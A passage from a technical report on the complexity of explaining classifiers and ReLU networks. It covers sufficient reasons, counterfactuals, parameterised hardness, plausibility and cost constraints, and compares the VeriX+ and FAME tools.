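*Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2022) asks whether monotonicity also makes the smallest explanations tractable. For ReLU networks with yes/no features, the Vertex Cover network from earlier shows that it does not. That network is monotone, because adding a vertex to a set never uncovers an edge. On the all-ones input, the worst completion sets every free feature to 0, so a set of features is sufficient exactly when its vertices form a cover. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is therefore NP-complete. Without monotonicity the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete,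 and the complexity drops because monotonicity makes it easy to check whether a set is sufficient. Finding the nearest counterfactual to the all-zeros input remains NP-complete.

One might object that this network has negative weights, while engineers often guarantee monotonicity by allowing only non-negative ones. A different network meets the objection. A *clique* is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge, and deciding whether a graph has a clique of $k$ vertices is NP-complete. Let the label be 1 when

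$$\sum_{(u,v) \in E} \text{relu}(x_u + x_v - 1) \ge \frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

The sum counts the edges with both ends in the chosen set. A set of at most $k$ vertices can contain $k(k-1)/2$ edges only if it is a clique of size $k$. The all-zeros input therefore has a counterfactual within $k$ flips exactly when the graph has such a clique. All the weights in this network are 1, and only the biases are negative.

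Survey tables can be misleading on this question. The overview by Artelt and colleagues lists finding lowest-cost counterfactuals and minimum sufficient reasons as polynomial for monotonic classifiers, citing *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, but the algorithms in that paper find subset-minimal explanations, which are not necessarily the smallest. The overview also lists finding minimum sufficient reasons as polynomial for decision trees, although Barceló and colleagues proved that query NP-complete.

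### When only small explanations matter

People seldom want an explanation with 50 features, so one might hope that the queries become easy when the explanation is small. *Parameterised complexity* studies this kind of question by measuring running time in two quantities, the input length $N$ and a parameter $k$, such as the number of features in the explanation. It distinguishes three cases:

- A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm takes time $f(k) \cdot N^c$, where $f$ can be any computable function but the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$.
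- A problem is in the class XP if some algorithm takes time $N^{f(k)}$. This is polynomial for each fixed $k$, but the exponent may grow with $k$.
- A problem is *para-NP-hard* if it is NP-hard even for some fixed value of $k$.

Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable. An algorithm can pick any uncovered edge and try each of its two ends, since at least one must be in the cover. After $k$ such choices there are at most $2^k$ branches. To look for a cover of ten vertices in a graph with 1,000, the algorithm needs at most 1,024 branches, whereas checking every set of ten vertices would mean checking about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets.

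No fixed-parameter algorithm is known for the clique problem. The problem is complete for W[1], the first in a sequence of classes that continues with W[2], W[3] and so on. Theorists generally assume that problems hard for these classes are not fixed-parameter tractable.

For ensembles of linear models, explanation is para-NP-hard in the number of members, because two members are enough for NP-hardness. For tree ensembles, combining leaves shows that most of the queries are in XP when the parameter is the number of trees. Bassan and colleagues also prove W[1]-hardness, or its equivalent for coNP and counting problems, so the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with the number of trees.

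Under the same assumption, finding the nearest counterfactual for a ReLU network is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of changes. The Hitting Set network from earlier has one hidden layer and small weights, and the number of flips equals the number of chosen elements. Hitting Set is W[2]-hard when parameterized by that number. A program can still try every set of at most $k$ features, which takes roughly $n^k$ runs of the network.

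A second parameter can make the problem easier. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) treats the model as a black box and uses only a stored list of inputs and labels. An *anchor* is a set of features such that every stored input matching the explained input on all of them has the same label. If income and age form an anchor for a rejected loan application, the bank also rejected every stored applicant with the same income and age. One can also require that the anchor cover a given number of other rejected applicants.

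Finding an anchor with at most $k$ features is W[2]-hard in $k$, by a direct reduction from Hitting Set. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $k$ and $\delta$ together, where $\delta$ is the largest number of features in which any stored input with a different label differs from the explained one. An algorithm can repeatedly pick a stored input with a different label that the current set does not yet rule out, and branch on which of the at most $\delta$ differing features to add. After $k$ choices there are at most $\delta^k$ branches, which is 10,000 for $\delta = 10$ and $k = 4$.

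The problem is NP-hard even for $\delta = 2$, so a small $\delta$ alone is not enough to make it tractable. Ordyniak and colleagues note that differences between inputs tend to be surprisingly small in real datasets, which favours their algorithm. The method never examines the model, so it works for any classifier, including a ReLU network. For the same reason, an anchor is not guaranteed to hold for applicants who are not in the list.

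When the model is the input, the analysis can also use parameters that describe the model's structure. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) identifies cases with efficient algorithms using the size of the explanation, the number of rules in a model and structural properties of decision trees. These parameters suit models made of explicit tests and rules. For a ReLU network, one natural structural parameter is the number of layers.

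### Does depth make a network harder to explain?

The classes P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ cannot show that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. The nearest-counterfactual query is NP-complete with one hidden layer and still in NP with a hundred, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterfactual. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for networks hold even for a small, fixed number of layers. To distinguish networks by depth, they used parameterised complexity, with the number of flips as the parameter $k$.

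Neural networks can be compared with circuits made of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The reference problem is to decide whether a given circuit outputs 1 for some input with exactly $k$ ones. A gate is large if it has more inputs than some fixed bound. The class W(Maj)[$t$] contains the problems that reduce to the reference problem for circuits of bounded depth in which no path passes through more than $t$ large gates. Nobody has proved that the hierarchy of these classes is *strict*, meaning that each increase in $t$ adds new problems.

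The result applies to *restricted* networks, in which the number of digits in each weight and bias is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of neurons. For every $t \ge 1$, the nearest-counterfactual query for restricted networks with $3t + 3$ layers is

$$\text{hard for W(Maj)}[t] \quad \text{and contained in W(Maj)}[3t + 7].$$

With $t = 1$, the query for 6-layer networks is in W(Maj)[10], and with $t = 11$, the query for 36-layer networks is hard for W(Maj)[11]. If the hierarchy is strict, then for this query, restricted networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable in terms of complexity than those with 36.

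The proof translates in both directions. To turn a circuit into a network, it replaces each majority gate with two ReLU units. If $s$ of the gate's $r$ inputs are 1, then

$$\text{relu}\big(s - \lfloor r/2 \rfloor\big) - \text{relu}\big(s - \lfloor r/2 \rfloor - 1\big)$$

is 1 when $s > r/2$ and 0 otherwise. With five inputs, for example, three ones give 1 − 0 = 1 and two ones give 0 − 0 = 0.

To turn a network into a circuit, the proof first scales all weights to integers. It can then replace a ReLU unit whose value is at most $B$ with threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, because $\text{relu}(z)$ equals the number of integers $j$ from 1 to $B$ with $z \ge j$. This step requires the limit on the weights, since weights with many bits could make $B$ exponentially large. A known result then converts the threshold units into majority gates. The resulting circuit is four levels deeper than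 the network.

The translations are not exact, so the theorem separates only depths that are far apart. It ranks 6 layers against 36, 9 against 45 and 12 against 54, but not 6 against 12.

The result also has little bearing on practice. Explaining even a network with one hidden layer is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of flips, so shallow networks probably have no fixed-parameter algorithm either. Trying every set of at most $k$ features takes the same number of runs at any depth, though each run takes longer in a deeper network. The theorem does not provide a faster method for 6-layer networks, and it covers only one query.

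It also compares classes of networks of unlimited width, so a particular 36-layer network can be easier to explain than a particular 6-layer one. If the 36-layer network's first hidden layer has two units with small integer weights, the table of sums finds its nearest counterfactual quickly. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this for all 6-layer networks unless P = NP.

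## What changes with continuous features, plausible inputs and unequal costs?

Most of the results so far assume yes/no features, count every flip equally and allow any combination of values. Real applications rarely fit these assumptions. For example, income is an amount, a steady job is harder to get than a guarantor, and some combinations of answers never occur.

### The distance to a hyperplane

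With continuous features, the inputs whose weighted sum equals the threshold form a flat surface called a *hyperplane*, which is a line when there are two features. Suppose an input has label 0 and margin $m$, and we add $\delta_i$ to each feature $i$. The label changes if

$$w \cdot \delta = w_1\delta_1 + \dots + w_n\delta_n \ge m.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot \delta$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is Euclidean length. The change must therefore have length at least $m/\lVert w\rVert$. The change $\delta = m\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ has exactly this length, so it leads to the nearest counterfactual.

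For example, let the weights be 3 and 4, the threshold 10 and the input (1, 0.5). The sum is 5, the margin is 5 and $\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the distance is 1. The nearest counterfactual is (1.6, 1.3), where the sum is 4.8 + 5.2 = 10.

The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance used. Under the $\ell_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, it changes only the feature with the largest weight, from 0.5 to 1.75. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest single change, it raises both features by 5/7. When features have upper and lower limits, both versions become *linear programs*, problems that optimise a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, and these can be solved in polynomial time. To change the label from 1 to 0, the classifier's weighted sum has to fall strictly below the threshold, so there is no nearest counterfactual, although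 some lie arbitrarily close to the hyperplane.

### On/off patterns in a ReLU network

A ReLU unit is *on* when the sum inside it is positive and *off* otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network's final sum is a weighted sum of the features, and the condition that a given unit is on or off is a linear inequality. Finding the nearest counterfactual among the inputs that share one pattern of on and off units is therefore a linear program.

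The small network from the start of the report has the final sum $\text{relu}(s) - 2\,\text{relu}(s - 1) - 1$, where $s = x_1 + x_2$. It has three patterns:

| Unit $\text{relu}(s)$ | Unit $\text{relu}(s-1)$ | Region | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $s \le 0$ | $-1$ |
| on | off | $0 < s \le 1$ | $s - 1$ |
| on | on | $s > 1$ | $1 - s$ |

The final sum reaches 0 only where $s = 1$, so the nearest counterfactual to the input (0.9, 0.8) is 0.7 away in $\ell_1$ distance, for example at (0.2, 0.8).

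With 50 hidden units there could be more than $10^{15}$ activation patterns, each with its own linear program, but many never occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that splits the input space one layer at a time and lists only the patterns that occur on a full-dimensional region of inputs. For $d$ features and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units, the number of regions is at most on the order of $n^{hd}$. One hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 regions with two features, but can have more than $5 \times 10^{20}$ with 20.

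The exponent probably has to grow with the number of features, $d$. Froese and colleagues prove that even with one hidden layer, deciding whether the final sum is ever positive is W[1]-hard when parameterized by $d$.

Continuous features make one earlier problem easier. With yes/no features, the query was NP-complete with only two hidden units. With continuous features, two units have at most four on/off patterns, so four linear programs are enough to answer the query, however many digits the weights have. Sälzer and Lange (2022) note in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that the same holds for any fixed number of ReLU units. In the earlier Subset Sum network with weights 3, 4, 5 and 9, no set of flips reaches the target 11. With fractional changes, raising the feature of weight 9 to 1 and the feature of weight 5 to 0.4 gives 9 + 2 = 11.

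The effect of continuous features depends on how we measure distance. Suppose the features range from 0 to 1, the input is all zeros, and the distance is the number of changed features. Four hidden units can test whether $a \cdot x = t$ and $x_1 + \dots + x_n = k$ both hold. If at most $k$ features change, they can add up to $k$ only if exactly $k$ features rise to 1. Finding a counterfactual within this distance then means finding exactly $k$ of the numbers $a_i$ that add up to $t$, which is again an NP-complete problem.

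### Reachability

Neural network verifiers solve *reachability*, the problem of deciding whether some input satisfies given linear conditions on a network's input and output. Checking for a counterfactual that changes no feature by more than $r$ is a special case, with the input conditions $x_i - r \le z_i \le x_i + r$.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange agree with the conclusion but found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they didn't explain why a short input should exist. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each unit is on or off, which takes one bit per unit, and then solve a linear program. A solvable linear program always has a solution with polynomially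 many digits, so a short input does exist.

The hardness half starts from 3-SAT and has to force each input to be 0 or 1. The original proof tried to do this by requiring

$$\text{relu}(\varepsilon - x) + \text{relu}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$$

to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the input $x = 0.2$ gives 0 and passes, although it is close to neither 0 nor 1. The repaired test computes $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$ with two ReLU units, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

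Sälzer and Lange also show that one hidden layer is enough. In their network, the output condition amounts to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|x_i - \tfrac12\big| \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses}} \text{relu}(1 - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3) \;\ge\; \frac{n}{2},$$

where each $\ell$ is $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1 - x_i$ for a negated one. For features between 0 and 1, this holds only if every feature is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Now treat the condition as label 1 and explain the input $(\tfrac12, \dots, \tfrac12)$, which has label 0. A counterfactual that changes no feature by more than 1/2 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored in complexity terms, but this construction already makes the nearest-counterfactual query NP-complete for them.

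Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability is hard even when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. The hardness depends on the ReLU units, however. If every unit passes its sum on unchanged, reachability reduces to a single linear program (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026).

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove that reachability is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer. The input encodes a whole truth assignment in base 4, with the digit 1 for "true" and 3 for "false". For example, "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Successive layers read off one digit after another. The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap in which the output can change gradually. Binary digits would not work, because the leading digit jumps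 from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and a ReLU network is continuous. With one unit per layer the problem is in P, and the cases of two and three units remain open. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that if a network of width 4 repeatedly takes its own output as input, no algorithm can decide in general whether it ever reaches a given region.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes a result by Soltanalian about networks in which small random noise disturbs every weight and bias. No exact verifier for such networks runs in expected polynomial time unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. This suggests that hard networks are not rare accidents that a little noise would remove. However, the noise is added to worst-case networks, so the result does not cover networks that come from training.

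The minimum-sufficient-reason query remains in Σ₂ᵖ when features are continuous, because the pattern of "there is" and "for every" in a question about inputs determines its complexity class. Wurm shows this using a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag.

### When some changes cost more than others

A counterfactual that shows someone how to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one is often called *recourse*. Artelt and colleagues note that the cost of recourse depends heavily on the application, although many programs measure it with a standard distance.

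Suppose the rejected loan applicant rates the effort of each possible change. The margin is 5, and a set of changes succeeds if its scores total at least 5:

| Change | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 4 | 5 |
| Clean payment record | 3 | 4 |
| Savings | 2 | 2 |
| Guarantor | 2 | 3 |

Sorting by score selects the job and the payment record, at a cost of 9. Sorting by score per unit of cost selects savings and the job, at a cost of 7. The successful change with the lowest cost is to savings and the payment record, at a cost of 6. Both sorting methods miss it because the exchange argument holds only when every feature has the same cost.

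The task is to minimise the total cost $\sum_{i \in C} c_i$ over all sets $C$ whose scores total at least $m$, which is the *minimum knapsack* problem. It is NP-hard by reduction from Subset Sum. The reduction gives each number $a_i$ a feature with score $a_i$ and cost $a_i$, and sets both the margin and the budget to the target. A successful change within the budget must then use numbers that sum to exactly the target. Finding a minimum sufficient reason becomes NP-hard in the same way if some features cost more to include than others.

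The reduction needs long numbers. For small integer scores, a table of the lowest cost for each total gives the answer:

| Changes considered so far | at least 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| job | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| job, record | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| job, record, savings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| all four | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Adding savings to the table lowers the entry for 5 to 2 + 4 = 6, the cost of savings plus the lowest cost of gaining the other 3 points. When the numbers are long, rounding the costs gives a polynomial-time method that comes within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost. No such approximation is possible for ReLU networks, because even deciding whether a counterfactual exists is NP-complete.

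Unequal costs also add little difficulty if features can change by fractions, and make the problem hard only when each change is all-or-nothing. With fractional changes, the applicant could take the changes in order of score gained per unit of cost, starting with the highest, and stop partway through the last one. The full savings change and three quarters of the job change would cost 2 + 3.75 = 5.75.

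In practice one can pass the problem to an integer programming solver, a program for linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. With $u_i = 1$ if feature $i$ changes and 0 otherwise, the solver minimises

$$\sum_i c_iu_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_iu_i \ge m, \quad u_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu used this approach for linear classifiers in 2019. It allows further conditions, such as a ban on changing age, and it can prove that an applicant has no recourse. The program needs one yes/no variable for each possible change. A similar program for a ReLU network generally also needs one for each hidden unit, to record whether the unit is on.

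### Plausible inputs

A counterfactual is of little use if it describes an applicant who could not exist. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) therefore add a second model, a *plausibility classifier* $\pi$, which outputs 1 for realistic inputs. A counterfactual $z$ must satisfy $\pi(z) = 1$, and a sufficient reason has to fix the decision only for realistic completions.

Suppose the bank accepts guarantors only from applicants without a steady job. An application with both is then unrealistic, so the change "get a job and a guarantor" no longer counts as a counterfactual. "No savings" and "missed payment" together become a sufficient reason for rejection, because the only approved application with those two features had both a job and a guarantor, with a sum of 4 + 3 + 2 − 3 = 6.

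Amir and colleagues prove that if the plausibility classifier is a ReLU network, explaining a linear classifier is as hard as explaining a ReLU network. Finding the nearest counterfactual becomes NP-complete, and finding a minimum sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Counting completions was already #P-complete for linear classifiers without the plausibility restriction.

The proof pairs any ReLU network $N$ with a trivial linear classifier. Given an input $x$ with $N(x) = 0$, the linear classifier gives label 1 to $x$ alone. For $x = (1, 0, 1)$, the weights 1, −1, 1 and the threshold 2 do this. Every other input is then a counterfactual for the linear classifier. If $N$ serves as the plausibility classifier, the plausible counterfactuals are exactly the inputs to which $N$ gives label 1, so finding the nearest one means finding the nearest counterfactual for $N$. If $N(x) = 1$, the proof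 negates $N$ first.

This construction marks the explained input $x$ itself as unrealistic, which seems like a flaw. One can fix it by replacing $N$ with a network that computes "$N(z) = 1$ or $z = x$", which makes $x$ realistic and leaves the counterfactuals unchanged.

The harder of the two models, $\pi$ or the classifier, determines the query's complexity. The complexity depends only on the classifier when $\pi$ accepts every input, and only on $\pi$ when the classifier singles out $x$. Combining the models does not move the query into a higher complexity class, because checking an input takes only one run of each.

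Finding the nearest counterfactual for a linear classifier becomes NP-complete when the counterfactual must also satisfy a plausibility classifier, even a linear one. Amir and colleagues again use Subset Sum. In a simple version, the classifier outputs 1 if the total of the chosen numbers is at least the target, and the plausibility classifier outputs 1 if the total is at most the target. A plausible counterfactual for the all-zeros input must therefore choose numbers that sum exactly to the target. A ReLU network can incorporate the plausibility condition, because "$N$ and $\pi$" is a slightly larger ReLU network, but two linear conditions generally do not combine into a single linear classifier.

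If the weights are small integers, a table indexed by both weighted sums solves the linear case. If the features are continuous, a single linear program can include any number of linear plausibility conditions. A bank could also count only the inputs in its records as realistic. It could then find the nearest realistic counterfactual for a linear or ReLU classifier by checking each stored input. Finding a minimum sufficient reason would still be NP-hard, even for a linear classifier that gives label 1 only to the all-ones input. A reason for that label must include, for every other stored input, at least one feature that is zero in that input. Finding the smallest such set of features is the Hitting Set problem.

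### "Even if" explanations

Someone may also want to know how much of an input could change without affecting the decision. In *Even-if Explanations*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024) define a *semifactual* as an input that has the same label as the given one and differs from it in as many features as possible. In their example, a company hires an applicant who asked for a full-time, on-site job at a low salary, and would have hired the same applicant even if they had asked for remote work and a higher salary.

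For a linear classifier, one sorts the features by score and flips them in that order, lowest first, until the next flip would change the label. In the loan example, the bank rejects the applicant as long as the total is below 5. Flipping income, savings, the guarantor and the payment record gives −3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 4, and flipping the job as well would give 8. The bank would still reject the applicant if these four of the five answers were different.

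This explanation is weaker than a sufficient reason. The only unchanged feature is "no steady job", which does not determine the decision by itself. If the applicant kept the good income and made the other three changes, the sum would be 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, enough for approval. A semifactual describes one input, and in this one the loss of income offsets the improvements.

For ReLU networks, Alfano and colleagues prove that the query is NP-complete by a reduction from *Independent Set*, the problem of choosing as many vertices as possible with no edge between any two. A network with label 1 when

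$$\sum_{(u,v) \in E} \text{relu}(x_u + x_v - 1) = 0$$

shows why. From the all-zeros input, which has label 1, the farthest input with the same label is the largest independent set. Artelt and colleagues call for studies of whether semifactuals are easier to approximate. For this network they are not, because David Zuckerman proved that approximating the largest independent set within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

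As with counterfactuals, giving some changes more weight than others turns the linear case into the ordinary knapsack problem.

### Counterfactuals that survive retraining

A bank may retrain its classifier before a rejected applicant makes the suggested changes. A *robust* counterfactual must have the desired label under every model in a given set of possible retrained models.

The overview by Artelt and colleagues lists no result for linear classifiers, but one natural case is easy. Suppose each weight may shift by at most $\rho$ and the threshold $t$ stays fixed. For yes/no features, the least favourable shift lowers the weight of every feature whose value is 1, so an altered application $z$ is safe exactly when

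$$\sum_i (w_i - \rho)\,z_i \ge t.$$

This classifier is also linear, so sorting still finds the smallest change. With $\rho = 0.5$, the loan weights become 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −3.5. Five pairs of changes led to approval before. Now only changing the job and the payment record does, with a sum of 3.5 + 2.5 = 6. The other four pairs each sum to 4.

If the successors can be an arbitrary list of models, two linear models are enough to make the problem NP-hard. One can force the total to be at least the target, and the other can force it to be at most the target. But ordinary retraining is unlikely to produce two models with opposite weights, so this result has little relevance to it.

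For ReLU networks, the robust query is NP-hard, since the set of successors may contain only the current network. Uncertain weights also make the conditions nonlinear in a network with several layers, because an uncertain weight multiplies a value that itself depends on uncertain weights. Wurm proves that reachability with uncertain weights is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. This class contains NP and may be larger. The result holds even without ReLU units and when each weight can vary only slightly. Wurm's problem also lets the input vary, whereas checking a proposed counterfactual keeps it fixed, so the theorem does not directly give the complexity of that check.

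### Where the linear advantage ends

The table compares the families on finding the nearest counterfactual or, in the "even if" row, the farthest input with the same label. Features are yes/no except in the first row, where distance is the largest change to any one feature.

| Addition | Linear classifier | Linear, small integer weights and costs | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous features | in P | in P | NP-complete |
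| "Even if" explanation | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Each weight may shift by up to $\rho$ | in P | in P | NP-hard |
| Unequal costs | NP-complete | in P | NP-complete |
| Linear plausibility classifier | NP-complete | in P | NP-complete |
| ReLU plausibility classifier | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Unequal costs and linear plausibility conditions make linear classifiers lose their advantage in ease of explanation only when the numbers involved have many digits, but a ReLU plausibility classifier removes that advantage even when every weight is small. A bank that chose a linear model because it is easy to explain would, in the worst case, lose that benefit by using a neural network to decide which explanations are realistic.

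## How large are the ReLU networks that can be explained exactly in practice?

In published results, exact tools have explained image classifiers with several hundred to a few thousand inputs, but the guarantee usually holds only for slight changes to the image. These tools split an explanation query into many small questions and pass each one to a solver. The hardness results concern the worst network of each size, so they do not determine how long a particular trained network takes to explain.

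### Writing a network as constraints

Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the units themselves. Let $z$ be the sum inside a unit and $h = \text{relu}(z)$ its output, and suppose that $z$ always lies between a lower bound $L < 0$ and an upper bound $U > 0$. An integer programming solver can represent the unit with a yes/no variable $a$ and four inequalities:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le U a, \qquad h \le z - L(1 - a).$$

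If $a = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h = z$, so the unit is on. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$, so it is off. Other verifiers keep the unit as it is and split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case when necessary. Both approaches can face $2^k$ cases when $k$ units are undecided. A unit whose sum cannot change sign needs no yes/no variable, so good bounds on the sums remove cases before the search begins.

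A network with three features between 0 and 1 and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand. Its final sum is

$$f(x) = \text{relu}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \text{relu}(x_1 + x_3 - 1) - 1,$$

and the label is 1 if $f(x) \ge 0$. The input (1, 1, 0) has $f = 2 - 0 - 1 = 1$ and so has label 1.

### One run of the deletion loop

Each check in the deletion algorithm described earlier becomes one solver call. For this network, the solver looks for an input with $f < 0$ that agrees with (1, 1, 0) on the features still fixed. If there is one, the feature being tested must stay fixed.

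| Call | Free features | Final sum | Solver's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2x_1 - 1$ | (0, 1, 0) gives −1 | keep 1 |
| 2 | 2 | $x_2$ | no solution | free 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | $x_2 - x_3$ | (1, 0, 1) gives −1 | keep 3 |

The loop returns {1, 3} after three calls, and this set is minimal for the reason given earlier. Explaining a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit takes 784 calls, one per pixel.

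In each of these calls, the fixed features determine whether each unit is on or off. In the third, for example, the sum inside the first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the sum inside the second lies between 0 and 1, so both units count as on and the call is one linear program. If all three features were free, the sums would range from −1 to 2 and from −1 to 1, and the solver might have to consider four cases. Calls therefore tend to get harder as the loop frees more features.

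The loop is also hard to run in parallel. Feature 3 could be freed if the other two stayed fixed, because the final sum would be $1 - x_3$. Feature 2 could also be freed on its own, but the third call shows that the two cannot be freed together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that individual checks do not justify freeing several features at once.

Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva proposed computing explanations with solvers in this way in 2019. VeriX, a 2023 system built on a neural network verifier, showed that the order of the features strongly affects the size of the reason and the running time. A linear classifier's scores give the right order, but a good order for a network depends on knowing which features are important, which is the information the explanation is meant to provide.

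The 2024 version, VeriX+, tests batches of consecutive features and halves any batch it cannot free as a whole. If only one of 1,024 features were needed, this would take about 20 calls instead of 1,024. The reduction is smaller when the needed features are many and scattered.

### Guarantees for a small neighbourhood

VeriX and most of its successors let a free feature move by at most some $\varepsilon$ from its current value, rather than take any value, so the free features range over a small box around the input. They do this partly for speed and partly to keep the reasons short.

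The restriction changes what the explanation means. In the example, suppose every feature may move by at most 0.3, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ are at least 0.7 and $x_3$ is at most 0.3. The lowest final sum in this box is 0.1. The empty set is therefore a sufficient reason within the box, although over all inputs every sufficient reason needs two features. A reason that holds for all inputs also holds in every box, but the reverse is false. A box-restricted reason explains why the decision is stable near this input, but a bank could not use it to tell an applicant which facts settled the decision.

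### What bounds and abstraction contribute

*Abstraction* replaces the network with a simpler model that can produce every output the network can, and possibly others. If the simpler model cannot reach the other label, neither can the network, but if it can, the network still might not.

The crudest version bounds each unit separately. In a box of size $\varepsilon$, the first unit outputs at least $2 - 3\varepsilon$ and the second at most $\varepsilon$, so $f$ is at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$. This bound is loose because the first unit is lowest when $x_1$ is small and the second is highest when $x_1$ is large.

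A better version encloses each undecided unit between straight lines. The sum $z$ inside the second unit lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and on that range $\text{relu}(z)$ never exceeds $(z + \varepsilon)/2$. Substituting this line gives a linear lower bound for the whole network:

$$f(x) \;\ge\; 1.5x_1 + x_2 - 0.5x_3 - 1.5 - 0.5\varepsilon.$$

| Method | Lowest final sum it can guarantee | Largest box in which it proves label 1 |
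|---|---|---|
| Separate bound for each unit | $1 - 4\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ |
| Straight lines | $1 - 3.5\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon \approx 0.286$ |
| Exact, with one case split | $1 - 3\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon \approx 0.333$ |

At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, both fast bounds fail to prove that the label cannot change, although it cannot. Splitting the second unit into its two cases proves it, because $f$ is at least 0.1 in each. Leading verifiers combine these steps in a method called *branch and bound*, which computes fast bounds first, splits a unit where they fail, and repeats. The number of cases depends on how often the bounds fail, and it can stay far below $2^k$.

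FAME (Boumazouza and colleagues) uses the straight-line bound to free many features together. Because the bound is linear, freeing a feature reduces it by a fixed amount, much like a feature score in a linear classifier. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the bound is 0.85 at the input, and freeing features 1, 2 and 3 reduces it by 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15. The method starts with the smallest reductions and frees features 3 and 2, which reduce the bound by 0.45 in total. Freeing feature 1 as well would raise the total reduction to 0.9, which exceeds 0.85, so the method returns {1}. This is a valid reason within the box, but it is not minimal, since the exact check shows that feature 1 can also be freed.

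With two labels, sorting features by their effect on the bound frees as many as the bound allows. With more labels, the freed set must satisfy one inequality for each rival label. Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem with several constraints, which is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It then recomputes the bound for a smaller region and tries again. An optional exact run of VeriX+ at the end tests the remaining features.

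*Explaining, Fast and Slow* abstracts the network itself by merging units into a much smaller network. The merging ensures that any sufficient reason for the small network's prediction is also sufficient for the original's. If the small network is too coarse to show that a feature can be left out of the explanation, the method restores some of the detail.

### Measured size and running time

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), using an Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They started with 100 images per dataset and averaged over those whose label could change within the box. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, free pixels could move by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs, or about 13 and 3 of the usual 255 grey levels.

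| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

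FAME's reasons are larger by about 19 features on the fully connected sign network, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. Its headline speed-up of 25 times, on the convolutional sign network, compares a bounds-only reason with one that VeriX+ proved minimal. When FAME must also prove minimality, the gain on that network falls to about a third, and on the fully connected digit network it disappears.

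However, the bounds accounted for almost all of the features removed. The final exact run removed less than one feature on average on the fully connected digit network, and practically none on the sign networks. On the convolutional networks, proving that no more features could be removed took most of the time.

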